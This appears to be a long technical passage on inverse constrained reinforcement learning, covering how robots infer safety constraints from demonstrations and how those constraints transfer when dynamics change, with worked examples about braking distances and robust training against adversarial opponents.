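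The CF-KKT method first learns a model of the robot's dynamics from the demonstrations. It then takes a short stretch of a demonstration, makes small random changes to the actions and uses the model to predict the result. If the changed version would have earned more total reward than the expert did, including reward after the stretch ends, the method treats it as an example of forbidden behaviour.

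Zhang and colleagues prove that this is correct given a perfect expert, an exact model and exact knowledge of the later reward. If the changed stretch broke no constraint and still led to a higher total reward, the expert could have followed it and continued in the best permitted way, so the expert's own trajectory would not have been optimal. With a good but imperfect expert, some harmless improvements would also be classed as forbidden. The proof also doesn't identify which step breaks the constraint, so training raises the average cost of the whole stretch.

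The second part of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe the best solution to a problem with constraints. If a small change to the expert's action would increase the reward, the conditions imply that a constraint prevents that change. Training therefore favours constraints whose boundary lies where the expert could not gain more reward without crossing it. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory, but training with them was unstable, so Zhang and colleagues apply a simplified version to each step.

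The first test of CF-KKT used four mazes. Accuracy was measured as the area where the learned and true forbidden regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest scores counted as forbidden, so the comparison tests how well each method learns the region's location and shape, but not its size. Robots that planned their routes with the CF-KKT maps spent 4% to 9% of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Some of that time was due to the steering, which cut across corners even with the true map.

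On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to ICSDICE, even though its constraint network learned from 50,000 recorded steps and ICSDICE had 200,000 more. In the best case, violations fell from 87.5 per 1,000 steps with ICSDICE to 2.8 with CF-KKT, while the return was about 10% lower. On a hopping robot, they fell from 111 to 18 per 1,000 steps, a large improvement but still far from the zero violations that a hard constraint requires.

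Engineers need much less data if they already know the form of the constraint and only have to estimate a number. For HalfCheetah, where the true limit is x = −3, Zhang and colleagues recovered −2.98 from a single demonstration by solving for the limit that best fits the KKT conditions. ICSDICE, given the same form and more data, estimated −1.23. For Ant, which has the same true limit, Zhang and colleagues estimated −2.05 from a single demonstration, which is too strict but safe. ICSDICE estimated −3.99, which would let the robot go almost one unit past the true limit.

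## How much do demonstrations reveal about a constraint?

A demonstration is direct evidence that the places an expert visited are permitted, but only indirect evidence that other places are forbidden, because an observer has to work out what the expert would have gained by going there. Many constraints therefore fit the same demonstrations, and the observer can choose among them only by adding assumptions.

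### What an expert's choices rule out

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) divides the space into cells, each either safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe. If another path would have earned more than the demonstrated one, at least one of its cells must be unsafe. Suppose a shortcut crosses cells 1, 2 and 3, and the expert has visited only cell 1. Then cell 2, cell 3 or both are unsafe. A new demonstration through cell 2 would show that cell 2 is safe, so cell 3 must be unsafe. But a cell that lies on neither a demonstrated path nor a higher-earning one could be safe or unsafe, however often the expert repeats the same trip.

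Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe all the cost functions that fit an optimal expert. For a hard constraint, their conditions amount to the following:

- An action that the expert takes has no cost.
- An action that the expert never takes, although it would earn more reward, must have a cost. Otherwise the expert could have done better.
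- An action that the expert never takes and that would earn no more reward has no cost.

The last condition is a choice in favour of leniency, because the expert's behaviour is no evidence either way about such an action.

Knowing the form of the constraint helps but may not be enough to identify it. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) notes that infinitely many parameter values can be consistent with the same demonstrations.

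### Too lenient or too strict

Suppose engineers record drivers merging onto a motorway in traffic so light that nobody merges with a gap of less than 50 m. The true minimum is 20 m, but any limit from 0 to 50 m fits the recordings.

An observer who prefers the smallest constraint infers no minimum gap, and a car trained without one may cut in with a gap of 5 m in dense traffic. An observer who forbids everything the drivers didn't do infers a minimum gap of 50 m, and a car trained with that limit waits on the slip road indefinitely when the gaps are 30 m.

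ICRL is usually lenient. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe its aim as finding the minimal set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. The 2020 paper on uncertainty instead keeps every constraint consistent with the demonstrations and counts a state as possibly unsafe if any of these constraints forbids it. A robot that avoids all such states is safe, provided the constraint's assumed form is right, but it may have no states left to move to.

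The expert may also have avoided a state for reasons unrelated to safety. A driver who never uses the left lane may be obeying a rule, may dislike fast traffic, or may keep right out of habit. An observer who misjudges the reward can also infer a constraint that doesn't exist. If the observer assumes that drivers only want to arrive early, when they also want to save fuel, their moderate speed looks like obedience to a speed limit. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, call the problem ill-posed because several pairs of reward and constraint can make the same behaviour optimal.

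Even without an unknown constraint, behaviour does not fully determine the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a standard model, two kinds of change to the reward leave an expert's behaviour unaffected. The first is any change in places the expert never goes, and the second is potential shaping, which adds bonuses and deductions that cancel out from step to step, so that no policy gains relative to another. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that the range of possible rewards can be even wider when the expert also obeys known safety constraints.

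### Is a separate constraint necessary?

The ICRL loop searches for three things at once: a cost function c, a multiplier λ that sets its price, and the policy π that is best at that price. With π_E for the expert's policy and J(π, r) for the return of π under reward r, the problem is:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of { J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) }

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for a cost function c and a multiplier λ under which the expert does as well as possible relative to the best competing policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) points out that λ and c appear only as a product. If the cost function can be scaled by any positive number, the search over c already covers every value of λc, so λ is unnecessary. The problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with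 a known reward r and a learned penalty c.

A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, as in the method of Anwar and colleagues, does not meet the condition on scale, because its cost cannot exceed 1 per step. Hugessen and colleagues instead use a network with unbounded output. They also add a term that keeps the cost near zero on the expert's steps, train separate critics for reward and cost, and periodically reset the last layer of the networks.

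They compared this method with the maximum-entropy method on the five simulated robots of the 2022 benchmark, using five runs per task. When the results were averaged over the tasks, the simpler method earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four summary statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of its gain over plain inverse reinforcement learning came from the term on the expert's own steps.

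The methods were also trained on HalfCheetah demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% contained violations. The simpler method and the maximum-entropy method both ended with almost no violations, and the simpler one earned more reward, though the difference was significant only at 20%. An older adversarial method earned no reward before its first violation at any level.

This is good evidence that the extra multiplier is not needed for learning, but weaker evidence that removing it improves the results. The two methods also trained the policy with different algorithms, SAC and PPO. When Hugessen and colleagues rebuilt the maximum-entropy method with SAC, it performed poorly. Results varied a lot between runs, and the methods were statistically indistinguishable on two of the five robots. Hugessen and colleagues do not claim that their method is always better.

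Yue and colleagues accept that the simpler method needs fewer samples. Their upper bound for it is lower than the full method's by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The full method needs more samples because it has to estimate which actions would have earned more reward than the expert's. These are upper bounds, so the real gap may be smaller.

They object that the simpler method can fail in new environments. It learns a correction to the reward that is just large enough to explain the expert, so a change in the rewards can cancel it. The penalty of 1.5 failed this way in the earlier example with a short route and a detour.

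Yue and colleagues tested this in four small grids, where an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden squares. In the original grids, the reward for reaching the goal was 1, and 5% of moves were random. In the new grids, the rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15, and 10% of moves were random. The simpler method learned faster in the original grids, but its corrections led to unsafe policies in the new grids. With the transferred cost functions, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

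These tests transferred a correction of fixed size, and a penalty fitted to a goal worth 1 is unlikely to deter an agent from a prize of 15. Hugessen and colleagues instead propose treating the learned penalty as a cost function in the new environment and finding a new multiplier for it. In the example with two routes, the short route was worth 2 more than the detour after the rewards changed. A multiplier above 4/3 raises the penalty from 1.5 to more than 2, so the agent takes the detour again. The benchmark on simulated robots did not test this kind of transfer.

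The two positions are therefore compatible. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can do the learning, but its result has to be converted back into a constraint before it is used elsewhere. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had already concluded something similar in 2023. They found that a constrained problem can be equivalent to one with a modified reward, but that the modified reward might not work under new dynamics or constraints.

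The guarantee that Yue and colleagues prove for a transferred cost function covers hard constraints, and only actions that break the constraint for a higher reward in both environments. If the expert had no reason to enter a dangerous place in the old environment, the cost function may be zero there and so fail to deter the agent when the new environment rewards entering. The guarantee does not hold for soft constraints, because new dynamics can offset a limited cost, although a change in reward alone cannot.

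### Separating the task from the constraint

Jang and colleagues offer evidence that a penalty learned by inverse reinforcement learning can transfer to a new task when it is given a new multiplier. Their method also does not need a known reward. It learns an overall reward from the demonstrations, then splits it into a task reward and a constraint. The user specifies which features the task reward may depend on, such as the positions of a tray and its destination. The method finds the task reward of this form that explains as much of the behaviour as possible, and treats the remainder as the constraint. For a new task, it sets the limit at the highest cost anywhere in the demonstrations, so that every demonstration satisfies the constraint.

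In the main simulation, a tray had to carry an upright object to a goal without tilting it more than 15°. Jang and colleagues trained the method on 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, then tested it in 6,000 settings with three kinds of object. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of them, and with unfamiliar objects its success rate was up to 72% higher than the older maximum-entropy method's. The constraint learned by the maximum-entropy method still contained parts of the original task, which interfered when the task changed. A real Franka arm, trained on 16 demonstrations with the bar, also carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far, but Jang and colleagues give no success counts for the real arm.

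How well the task reward can be separated from the constraint depends on the chosen features. Any behavior the task reward cannot express ends up in the constraint, so a demonstrator's tastes or habits would also be learned as rules.

### Choosing a level of confidence

Subramanian and colleagues let the user decide how cautious the inferred constraint should be. They interpret a trajectory's value as the share of people who would judge it safe. This share is uncertain when there are few demonstrations, so a network learns a Beta distribution over it. The method then uses a low estimate from that distribution. If the user chooses 90% confidence, the true share has a 90% probability of being at least as high as the estimate.

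In a simplified case, each similar demonstration counts as one piece of evidence that a manoeuvre is safe, and there is no evidence against it. The estimates are then:

| Similar demonstrations | Average | At 70% confidence | At 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Requiring more confidence makes the constraint much stricter when there is one demonstration, but makes little difference when there are 49. In the real method, the network computes how similar two trajectories are, and a demonstration can count as a fraction of a piece of evidence.

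This also gives a test for whether there are enough demonstrations. The user sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the method infers a constraint and trains a policy under it. If the policy's reward is below the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations, which loosen the inferred constraint at the same confidence level, and tries again. However, low reward can also result from a severe true constraint or a task that is hard to learn, and more demonstrations will not help in those cases.

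On a simulated walking robot with the confidence level set to 80%, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the violation rate ended below 20% each time. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. Balancing a pendulum was the only task where violations stayed frequent regardless of the number of demonstrations.

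A confidence of 80% means an 80% probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one, not that 80% of episodes will be safe. If the inferred constraint is too lenient, the policy might violate the true one in every episode or in none. The probability also comes from a trained network, so it is reliable only if the network measures similarity accurately. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a policy without violations.

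More recordings of the same trips add little information about places the expert never had reason to approach. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* therefore generates new demonstrations to narrow down the constraint, without needing any unsafe behaviour.

### Three models of an expert

All of these inferences rest on an assumption about how the expert chooses. The usual models are:

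- **Optimal:** the expert takes only actions with the highest expected return.
- **Boltzmann-rational:** the expert takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the return from taking a and acting perfectly afterwards. With β = 1, an action worth 1 more than the only alternative has a probability of 73%. With β = 3, it has 95%.
- **Maximum causal entropy:** the expert maximises its expected return plus α times the entropy of its choices, a measure of how random they are.

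The last two models can predict opposite preferences. Suppose one road leads to a destination worth 5, and a second leads to a junction with three roads worth 4.5 each. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 chooses the first road 62% of the time. A maximum-causal-entropy expert with α = 1 also values having several good options, and chooses the second road 65% of the time. An observer who mistakes this expert for a Boltzmann-rational one would conclude that something is wrong with the first road.

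Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions about the expert still lead to a usable reward. By their weaker standard, the inferred reward is usable if it has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Their stronger standard also requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Model the observer assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
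|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any expert that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and some others that have no simple description | A wrong α |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most robust of the three, and can handle, for example, an expert who takes the best action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. But none of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how the environment responds to actions, even under the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising, since researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily.

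The theorems assume unlimited data and require an exact match, so they do not measure how much harm a small error does. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount factor to produce a roughly correct reward, but they do not prove it.

### From rewards to constraints

These results extend only partly to constraints. An observer who learns a constraint as a penalty c is inferring a total reward r − c, and Skalse and Abate show that their results largely hold when the possible rewards are restricted. A tolerated error therefore still leaves the total reward with the right optimal policies, but the penalty itself can be wrong.

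Suppose an expert with β = 0.5 chooses between two permitted actions, worth 4 and 2. The expert takes the better one 73% of the time. An observer who assumes β = 1 expects 88%, and can explain the difference only by a penalty of 1 on the better action. That action is still worth more after the penalty, 3 against 2, so the inferred policy is right. But the observer has penalized a safe action, and if the penalty is later used as a constraint elsewhere, it may rule that action out.

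Hard constraints avoid this mistake, because an action the expert takes cannot be forbidden. A wrong β still changes how strong the evidence is about actions the expert does not take, as in the earlier example with five detours.

Skalse and Abate note that their negative results can fail when the possible rewards are restricted, so the theorem on wrong discount factors does not automatically apply to constraints. A small example shows that a wrong discount factor can still mislead an observer who is inferring constraints. Suppose an expert can collect 5 after one step or 10 after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, these are worth 4.5 and 3.5 now, so the expert takes the 5. An observer who assumes γ = 0.99 values them at 5.0 and 9.0, and wrongly concludes that a constraint blocks the way to the larger reward, when the expert simply discounts future rewards more heavily than the observer assumes.

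Methods that assume an optimal expert, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, are especially vulnerable to the expert's mistakes, because they wrongly treat each opportunity the expert overlooked as forbidden. The conditions of Yue and colleagues have the same weakness.

A learner with a wrong model of the dynamics can mistake an impossible shortcut for a forbidden one. Even a correctly inferred constraint depends on the dynamics. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), constraint inference recovers the states from which the system can no longer avoid failure. Those states change when the machine's brakes or weight change.

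## How can inferred constraints stay valid when the dynamics change?

Suppose an expert drives the robot towards the wall many times. The expert's robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s and never moves faster than that when it is 1 m from the wall. A learner could reasonably infer the constraint "stay at or below 2 m/s when 1 m from the wall".

Engineers then give this constraint to a second robot, whose worn brakes can decelerate it at only 1 m/s². From 2 m/s, it needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the wall. Its safe speed limit at 1 m from the wall is 1.41 m/s.

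"Do not hit the wall" is the right constraint for both robots. The speed limit also depends on the dynamics, meaning how the robot responds to its actions, so it is too lenient for a robot with weaker brakes than the expert's.

### Forbidden states and doomed states

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) show that the problem is general. They distinguish the failure set, the states where the constraint is already broken, from the backward reachable tube, all states from which failure is inevitable. For the robot, the failure set is contact with the wall. The tube also includes every state in which the braking distance is greater than the gap. If v is the speed and g is the gap, this means v² > 4g for the expert's robot and v² > 2g for the one with worn brakes.

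The central result is that a learner cannot use demonstrations to distinguish the two sets. An expert who only tries to avoid the wall never enters the tube, because that would mean hitting the wall later, and one who tries to avoid the tube also avoids the wall, because the wall is part of it. Both experts can therefore choose from the same policies, and they choose the same best one.

The argument assumes the worst possible disturbances. With ordinary gusts of wind, an expert could enter the tube and escape by luck.

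Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised learner recovers exactly the tube. The learner first trains a policy without any constraint, which visits every state at least occasionally. It then trains a classifier to tell this policy's states from the expert's. With ρ(s) for how often each of them visits state s, the best classifier gives the cost

c(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

This cost is infinite in every state the expert never visits. If the expert sometimes visits each state outside the tube, the states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube.

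Real experts visit only a small fraction of the safe states, so this classifier would also forbid the safe states they never visit. Recordings of several tasks with different starting points and goals help fill the gaps, because a state is permitted if any expert visits it even once.

Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while wind pushed it. An agile version of the car could reverse at a speed of 0.9, just above the maximum wind speed of 0.85. A less agile version could reverse at only 0.1 and turned about half as fast. For each version, they collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and inferred a constraint with a method that Kim and colleagues (2023) designed for demonstrations of several tasks. They also computed the tubes directly, using Hamilton–Jacobi reachability on a grid of 8 million cells.

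For both cars, the inferred constraint resembled the computed tube. Qadri and colleagues attributed the differences to parts of the state space that the experts rarely visited. The less agile car had the larger tube, while the agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle itself. Much of the earlier research used agile systems, which the paper says gave the impression that constraint inference always recovers the true constraint.

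### Using the limit on another machine

Whether the robot with worn brakes crashes depends on how it uses the constraint it has learned. Suppose it has the expert's full limit, v² ≤ 4g, and only checks whether its current state satisfies that limit. It approaches at a steady 2 m/s, reaches the limit 1 m from the wall and brakes as hard as it can. Half a metre later it is still moving at 1.73 m/s, above the limit of 1.41 m/s at that point, and can no longer avoid the wall.

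The robot could instead plan ahead with a model of its own brakes, and accept a state only if it can stay within the limit from then on. Full braking reduces v² by 2 per metre, while the limit on v² falls by 4. The robot can therefore stay within the limit until it stops only if v² ≤ 2g, which is its own safe limit. At 2 m/s, it has to start braking 2 m from the wall.

The limit is then safe even though it was learned from a machine with better brakes. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' guarantee for hard constraints. But a limit on average cost would let the robot occasionally exceed the expert's limit, and with worn brakes it might not recover.

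The table compares both directions of transfer.

| Expert's brakes | New robot's brakes | Learned limit at 1 m | New robot's true limit at 1 m | If it checks only the current state | If it plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s | 1.41 m/s | It can crash | Safe, at up to 1.41 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 1.41 m/s | 2 m/s | Safe but slow | Safe but slow |

In the second row, the robot moves about 29% slower than it could at every distance from the wall. Planning ahead doesn't help, because the learned constraint forbids states that are safe for this robot.

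Qadri and colleagues analyse such transfers mathematically, without training policies to test them. They assume the new robot always obeys the learned constraint. Under this assumption, a constraint learned from an extremely agile robot transfers without loss, because that robot's tube is the same as the failure set. A constraint learned from a less agile robot makes a more agile one too cautious.

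They also conclude that a constraint learned from a moderately agile machine makes a less agile one too cautious. This doesn't follow if, as they assume, the less agile machine's tube contains the other one. To be safe, the less agile machine must already stay out of both tubes, so the learned constraint rules out nothing that was safe for it. The first row of the table is an example. The machine could still be too cautious if the inferred constraint is larger than the expert's real tube.

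Sometimes the new machine cannot obey the inferred constraint at all. An aeroplane that flies too slowly near the ground will stall and crash, so someone observing aeroplanes would infer that low speeds are forbidden. A helicopter would violate this constraint before it took off, and again whenever it hovered.

### Separating the constraint from the dynamics

A safer approach is to recover the wall and then compute a new limit for each robot. In this example, the wall can be recovered from the learned limit. A stationary robot is safe anywhere except in the wall, so the wall is wherever even a speed of zero is forbidden. This only works for robots that can stop, and only if the expert nearly stopped close to the wall.

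Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. For machines that can brake at 1, 2 and 8 m/s², the speed limits 1 m from the wall are 1.41, 2 and 4 m/s, so the combined constraint forbids only speeds above 4 m/s there. The more agile the best machine is, the closer the combined constraint comes to forbidding only the wall itself. It is then far too lenient to use as a check on the current state, so every robot has to plan ahead. If any one of the inferred constraints misses part of an obstacle, the combined constraint misses it too.

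They also suggest inferring the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. A learner that can use only the distance to the wall cannot learn a speed limit. Because the expert visits every distance above zero, the learner can forbid only contact. But engineers have to know in advance which features matter. A rule to drive slowly near people depends on speed, so this learner would miss it.

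The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method that uses only features, not the expert's reward. The method, by Lindner and colleagues (2024), averages each expert's features over time and allows a new policy only if its averages are a mixture of the experts' averages. If one of the features counts collisions and no expert ever collided, the new robot is not allowed to collide either, whatever the condition of its brakes. If the features record only speed, worn brakes cause the same problem as before. According to the survey, the method also treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe, so it may perform poorly on new tasks.

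McPherson and colleagues (2021) separated the constraint from the dynamics in another way, which the survey also describes. Their method infers a set of forbidden states and, for each one, a highest acceptable probability of entering it. An action is allowed in state s if

P(next state is s̄ | s, a) ≤ ψ(s̄) for every forbidden state s̄

where ψ(s̄) is that highest probability. Suppose it is 5% for a ditch beside a road. If a fast turn has a 1% chance of ending in the ditch when the road is dry and a 10% chance when it is wet, the same constraint permits the turn in dry weather and forbids it in wet weather. The rule considers only the next state, however, so it can still allow an action that makes a later accident unavoidable.

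All of these methods restrict the form of the constraint, which can also make inference less sensitive to a wrong model. As the last section explained, Skalse and Abate found that no standard model of an expert tolerates errors in the dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a model may tolerate some of these errors if only certain rewards are possible. For example, suppose an observer knows that the constraint is a wall either 3 m or 5 m away. If the expert drives 4 m and stops, the wall must be at 5 m, even if the observer is wrong about the brakes.

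### The cost of a wrong model

The dynamics can also be wrong during inference, because the ICRL loop usually trains its policies in a simulator. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the expert's, the expert seems to slow down too early, and the learner infers a stricter limit than is needed to avoid hitting the wall.

The expert passes the 1 m mark at 2 m/s and still stops before the wall. If the simulated brakes are too weak, a simulated robot that copies this speed hits the wall, so no constraint can make the simulated policy match the expert. The learner has to compromise between permitting the expert's speed and forbidding the collision it causes in the simulator.

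For inferred rewards, *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) bounds the return that a learner loses when its dynamics differ from the expert's. The basic calculation for such bounds compares one fixed policy under two models. Let D be the largest total difference between the models' next-state probabilities for any state and action. If rewards lie between −R and R, the two returns differ by at most

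γDR / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the number of steps at which the models can diverge, and the other comes from how much reward each divergence can affect.

The bound grows quickly. If D is 0.01, the models assign only half a percent of the probability differently, but at γ = 0.99 the bound is 99R, and no return can exceed 100R. It is even less informative for machines with predictable motion. After half a second, robots that brake at 1.9 and 2 m/s² are only about a centimetre apart, but they are in different states, so D has its maximum value of 2. The bound is more useful for small problems with random movements, such as a grid in which the agent sometimes slips.

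The 2020 paper also proposes a robust variant of maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which was more robust than the standard method in experiments with mismatched dynamics. But both the bound and the variant concern rewards, and a policy can break a safety constraint while losing very little return.

### Planning for the worst model

When engineers know the constraint but not the exact dynamics, they can train a policy for the worst model in a set. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) defines this problem as a robust constrained Markov decision process. With P for the set of possible models p, one general form of it is:

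maximise over π: min over p in P of J(π, p)

subject to: max over p in P of J_C(π, p) ≤ d

The policy must stay within the cost limit under every model in the set, and it maximises its worst-case return across those models. If the robot's brakes could have any strength from 1 to 2 m/s², the worst model for safety has brakes of 1 m/s², so the robot drives no faster than 1.41 m/s when it is 1 m from the wall. If its brakes are stronger than that, it drives more slowly than necessary.

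The dynamics model that is worst for the cost may not be the worst for the reward. For instance, a delivery robot may be most dangerous on a slippery floor but slowest on a thick carpet. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) points out that an earlier algorithm protects either the reward or the constraint against the worst case, and proposes finding the worst case for the Lagrangian, which combines the two.

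*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem. A policy that satisfies its constraints in training may easily violate them in the real environment. But all three methods need to be given the constraint.

### Robust constraint inference

Xu and Liu extended this idea to unknown constraints in *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024). They show that a difference between the training and deployment environments can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. They call inferring a constraint despite this difference Robust Constraint Inference, and propose an algorithm for it called Adaptively Robust ICRL (AR-ICRL).

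AR-ICRL represents errors in the dynamics model as an opponent, a second policy that interferes with the first. The two play a Markov game, a Markov decision process in which the next state depends on the actions of several players. The opponent makes the environment behave worse than the model predicts, and the first policy must stay safe anyway.

In general form, this adds an opponent ν to the ICRL objective from the last section:

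max over c, max over λ, min over π, max over ν of { J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, ν, r − λc) }

The policy π tries to maximize reward and minimize cost, and the opponent tries to prevent this. The expert's term has no opponent because the demonstrations come from a real system.

The algorithm has two main steps, which take the place of policy training and constraint adjustment in the ordinary loop:

1. It trains a robust policy against the opponent under the current constraint.
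2. It adjusts the constraint to bring the learned policies closer to the demonstrations.

The second step needs a model of how the expert chooses actions, and AR-ICRL works with both hard and soft optimality. A hard-optimal expert always takes the best permitted action, while a soft-optimal expert is more likely to take better actions. (Hard optimality is unrelated to hard constraints.) If an expert passes up the better of two actions even once, hard optimality implies that a constraint forbids the better action, but under soft optimality the choice is only weak evidence for a constraint.

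An opponent also makes demonstrations harder to interpret. Suppose the opponent can halve the robot's braking power. A policy that still avoids the wall passes the 1 m mark at no more than 1.41 m/s, whereas the expert, who has no opponent, passes it at 2 m/s. Adjusting the constraint to close this gap would loosen it, which could cancel some of the caution the opponent was meant to create.

One way to avoid this problem is to explain the expert's behaviour without an opponent and add the opponent only when training the policy for the new robot. This requires a good model of the expert's machine, and engineers who have one can also use the methods that separate the constraint from the dynamics.

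### Errors that an opponent can imitate

How much protection an opponent provides depends on what it can do. A common approach in robust reinforcement learning gives it a share α of the control:

executed action = (1 − α) · policy's action + α · opponent's action

The robot can normally accelerate at between −2 and 2 m/s². If the policy brakes fully and the opponent pushes fully forward with α = 0.25, the acceleration is 0.75 · (−2) + 0.25 · 2 = −1 m/s². The robot brakes half as hard as it normally could, as if its brakes were worn.

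The next table shows the accelerations, in m/s², that three commands produce. The slope in the second row is a downhill gradient of about 10%, which adds 1 m/s² to every acceleration.

| Change | Command −2 | Command 0 | Command +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn brakes | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Downhill slope | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Opponent with α = 0.25 | −2 to −1 | −0.5 to +0.5 | +1 to +2 |

The opponent can reproduce every effect of the worn brakes, so a policy that is safe against this opponent is also safe with those brakes. The opponent cannot reproduce the effect of the slope, where a robot rolling downhill gains speed faster than the policy accounts for and may pass its safe limit before it begins to brake. Raising α to 0.5 covers the middle column, but no value of α covers the last column, because the opponent can only choose actions that the robot could take.

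The same limitation applies to any effect that the machine's own controls cannot produce. A car cannot drive sideways, so an opponent that shares its steering and accelerator cannot imitate a gust that pushes it sideways. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats such effects separately. For instance, in the car experiment of Qadri and colleagues, the disturbance acted directly on the car's position. This approach covers more errors, but someone has to specify where the disturbance acts and how strong it can be.

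Delays are also difficult to imitate. If the brakes respond half a second late, the robot's movement depends on an earlier command, so the opponent can imitate the delay only if the state includes that command.

An opponent also cannot represent errors unrelated to the dynamics, such as a wrong assumption about the expert's reward. Liu and colleagues note that AR-ICRL mainly addresses mismatched transitions, not mismatched rewards or the resulting changes in how often a policy visits each state.

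### How strong the opponent should be

A stronger opponent covers larger errors but makes the policy more cautious. For the robot, full braking against an opponent with share α gives a deceleration of 2 − 4α, which leads to these limits:

| Opponent's share α | Guaranteed braking | Safe speed at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s |
| 0.1 | 1.6 m/s² | 1.79 m/s |
| 0.25 | 1 m/s² | 1.41 m/s |
| 0.4 | 0.4 m/s² | 0.89 m/s |
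| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, the robot is not guaranteed to slow down at all, so it is safe only if it stays still. Above 0.5, the opponent can push even a stationary robot into the wall, so no policy satisfies the constraint. Requiring robustness therefore becomes too cautious well before the opponent has full control.

Even a moderately strong opponent makes the policy more cautious than necessary, because the opponent can do things that the real fault cannot. Worn brakes never make a coasting robot speed up, but an opponent with α = 0.25 can accelerate it at 0.5 m/s². If engineers know that only the brakes wear out, a model that treats only the braking force as uncertain gives the same protection and restricts the policy less.

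Measurements are a better basis for choosing α than the policy's performance in the simulator, because tuning α for high reward in an accurate simulator would favour zero. If tests show that the brakes never lose more than a quarter of their strength, they always provide at least 1.5 m/s², and α = 0.125 is enough. The safe speed at 1 m is then 1.73 m/s. This is the same idea as conformance for shields.

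Another common design lets the opponent choose the whole action, but only with probability α at each step. It suits soft constraints, because the average effect is similar. With a hard constraint, it fails for any α above zero. Suppose the robot is standing still 1 m from the wall and α is 0.1. The opponent has a 1% chance of controlling both of the next two half-second steps, which is long enough to drive the robot into the wall at an acceleration of 2 m/s². No policy can rule this out, so no policy can guarantee zero violations. A probabilistic constraint, or an opponent that controls a fixed share of every action, avoids the problem.

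### Tests with noisy robots

Xu and Liu tested AR-ICRL on discrete problems, including grid worlds with random movements, and on simulated robots. They disturbed the robots' movements with fully random, partially random and adversarial noise. Liu and colleagues describe three of the robot tasks, in which HalfCheetah and Ant have their usual limit at x = −3 and a two-legged walking robot must not move its thigh beyond an angle of 0.6.

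According to the survey, AR-ICRL performed better than the other methods under all these kinds of noise. Xu and Liu also co-wrote the survey, so this is not an independent assessment. Still, the success with random noise is encouraging, because AR-ICRL trains against a deliberate opponent, which could easily have made it too cautious for milder conditions. Its success with adversarial noise is less surprising, since that noise is closer to what it trains against.

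Random noise partly cancels out over many steps, whereas worn brakes or a heavier load push in the same direction every time. In the 2022 benchmark, small random disturbances did little harm even to methods with no special protection. One could test the effect of a lasting change by inferring a constraint from one machine and using it on another with permanently weaker motors.

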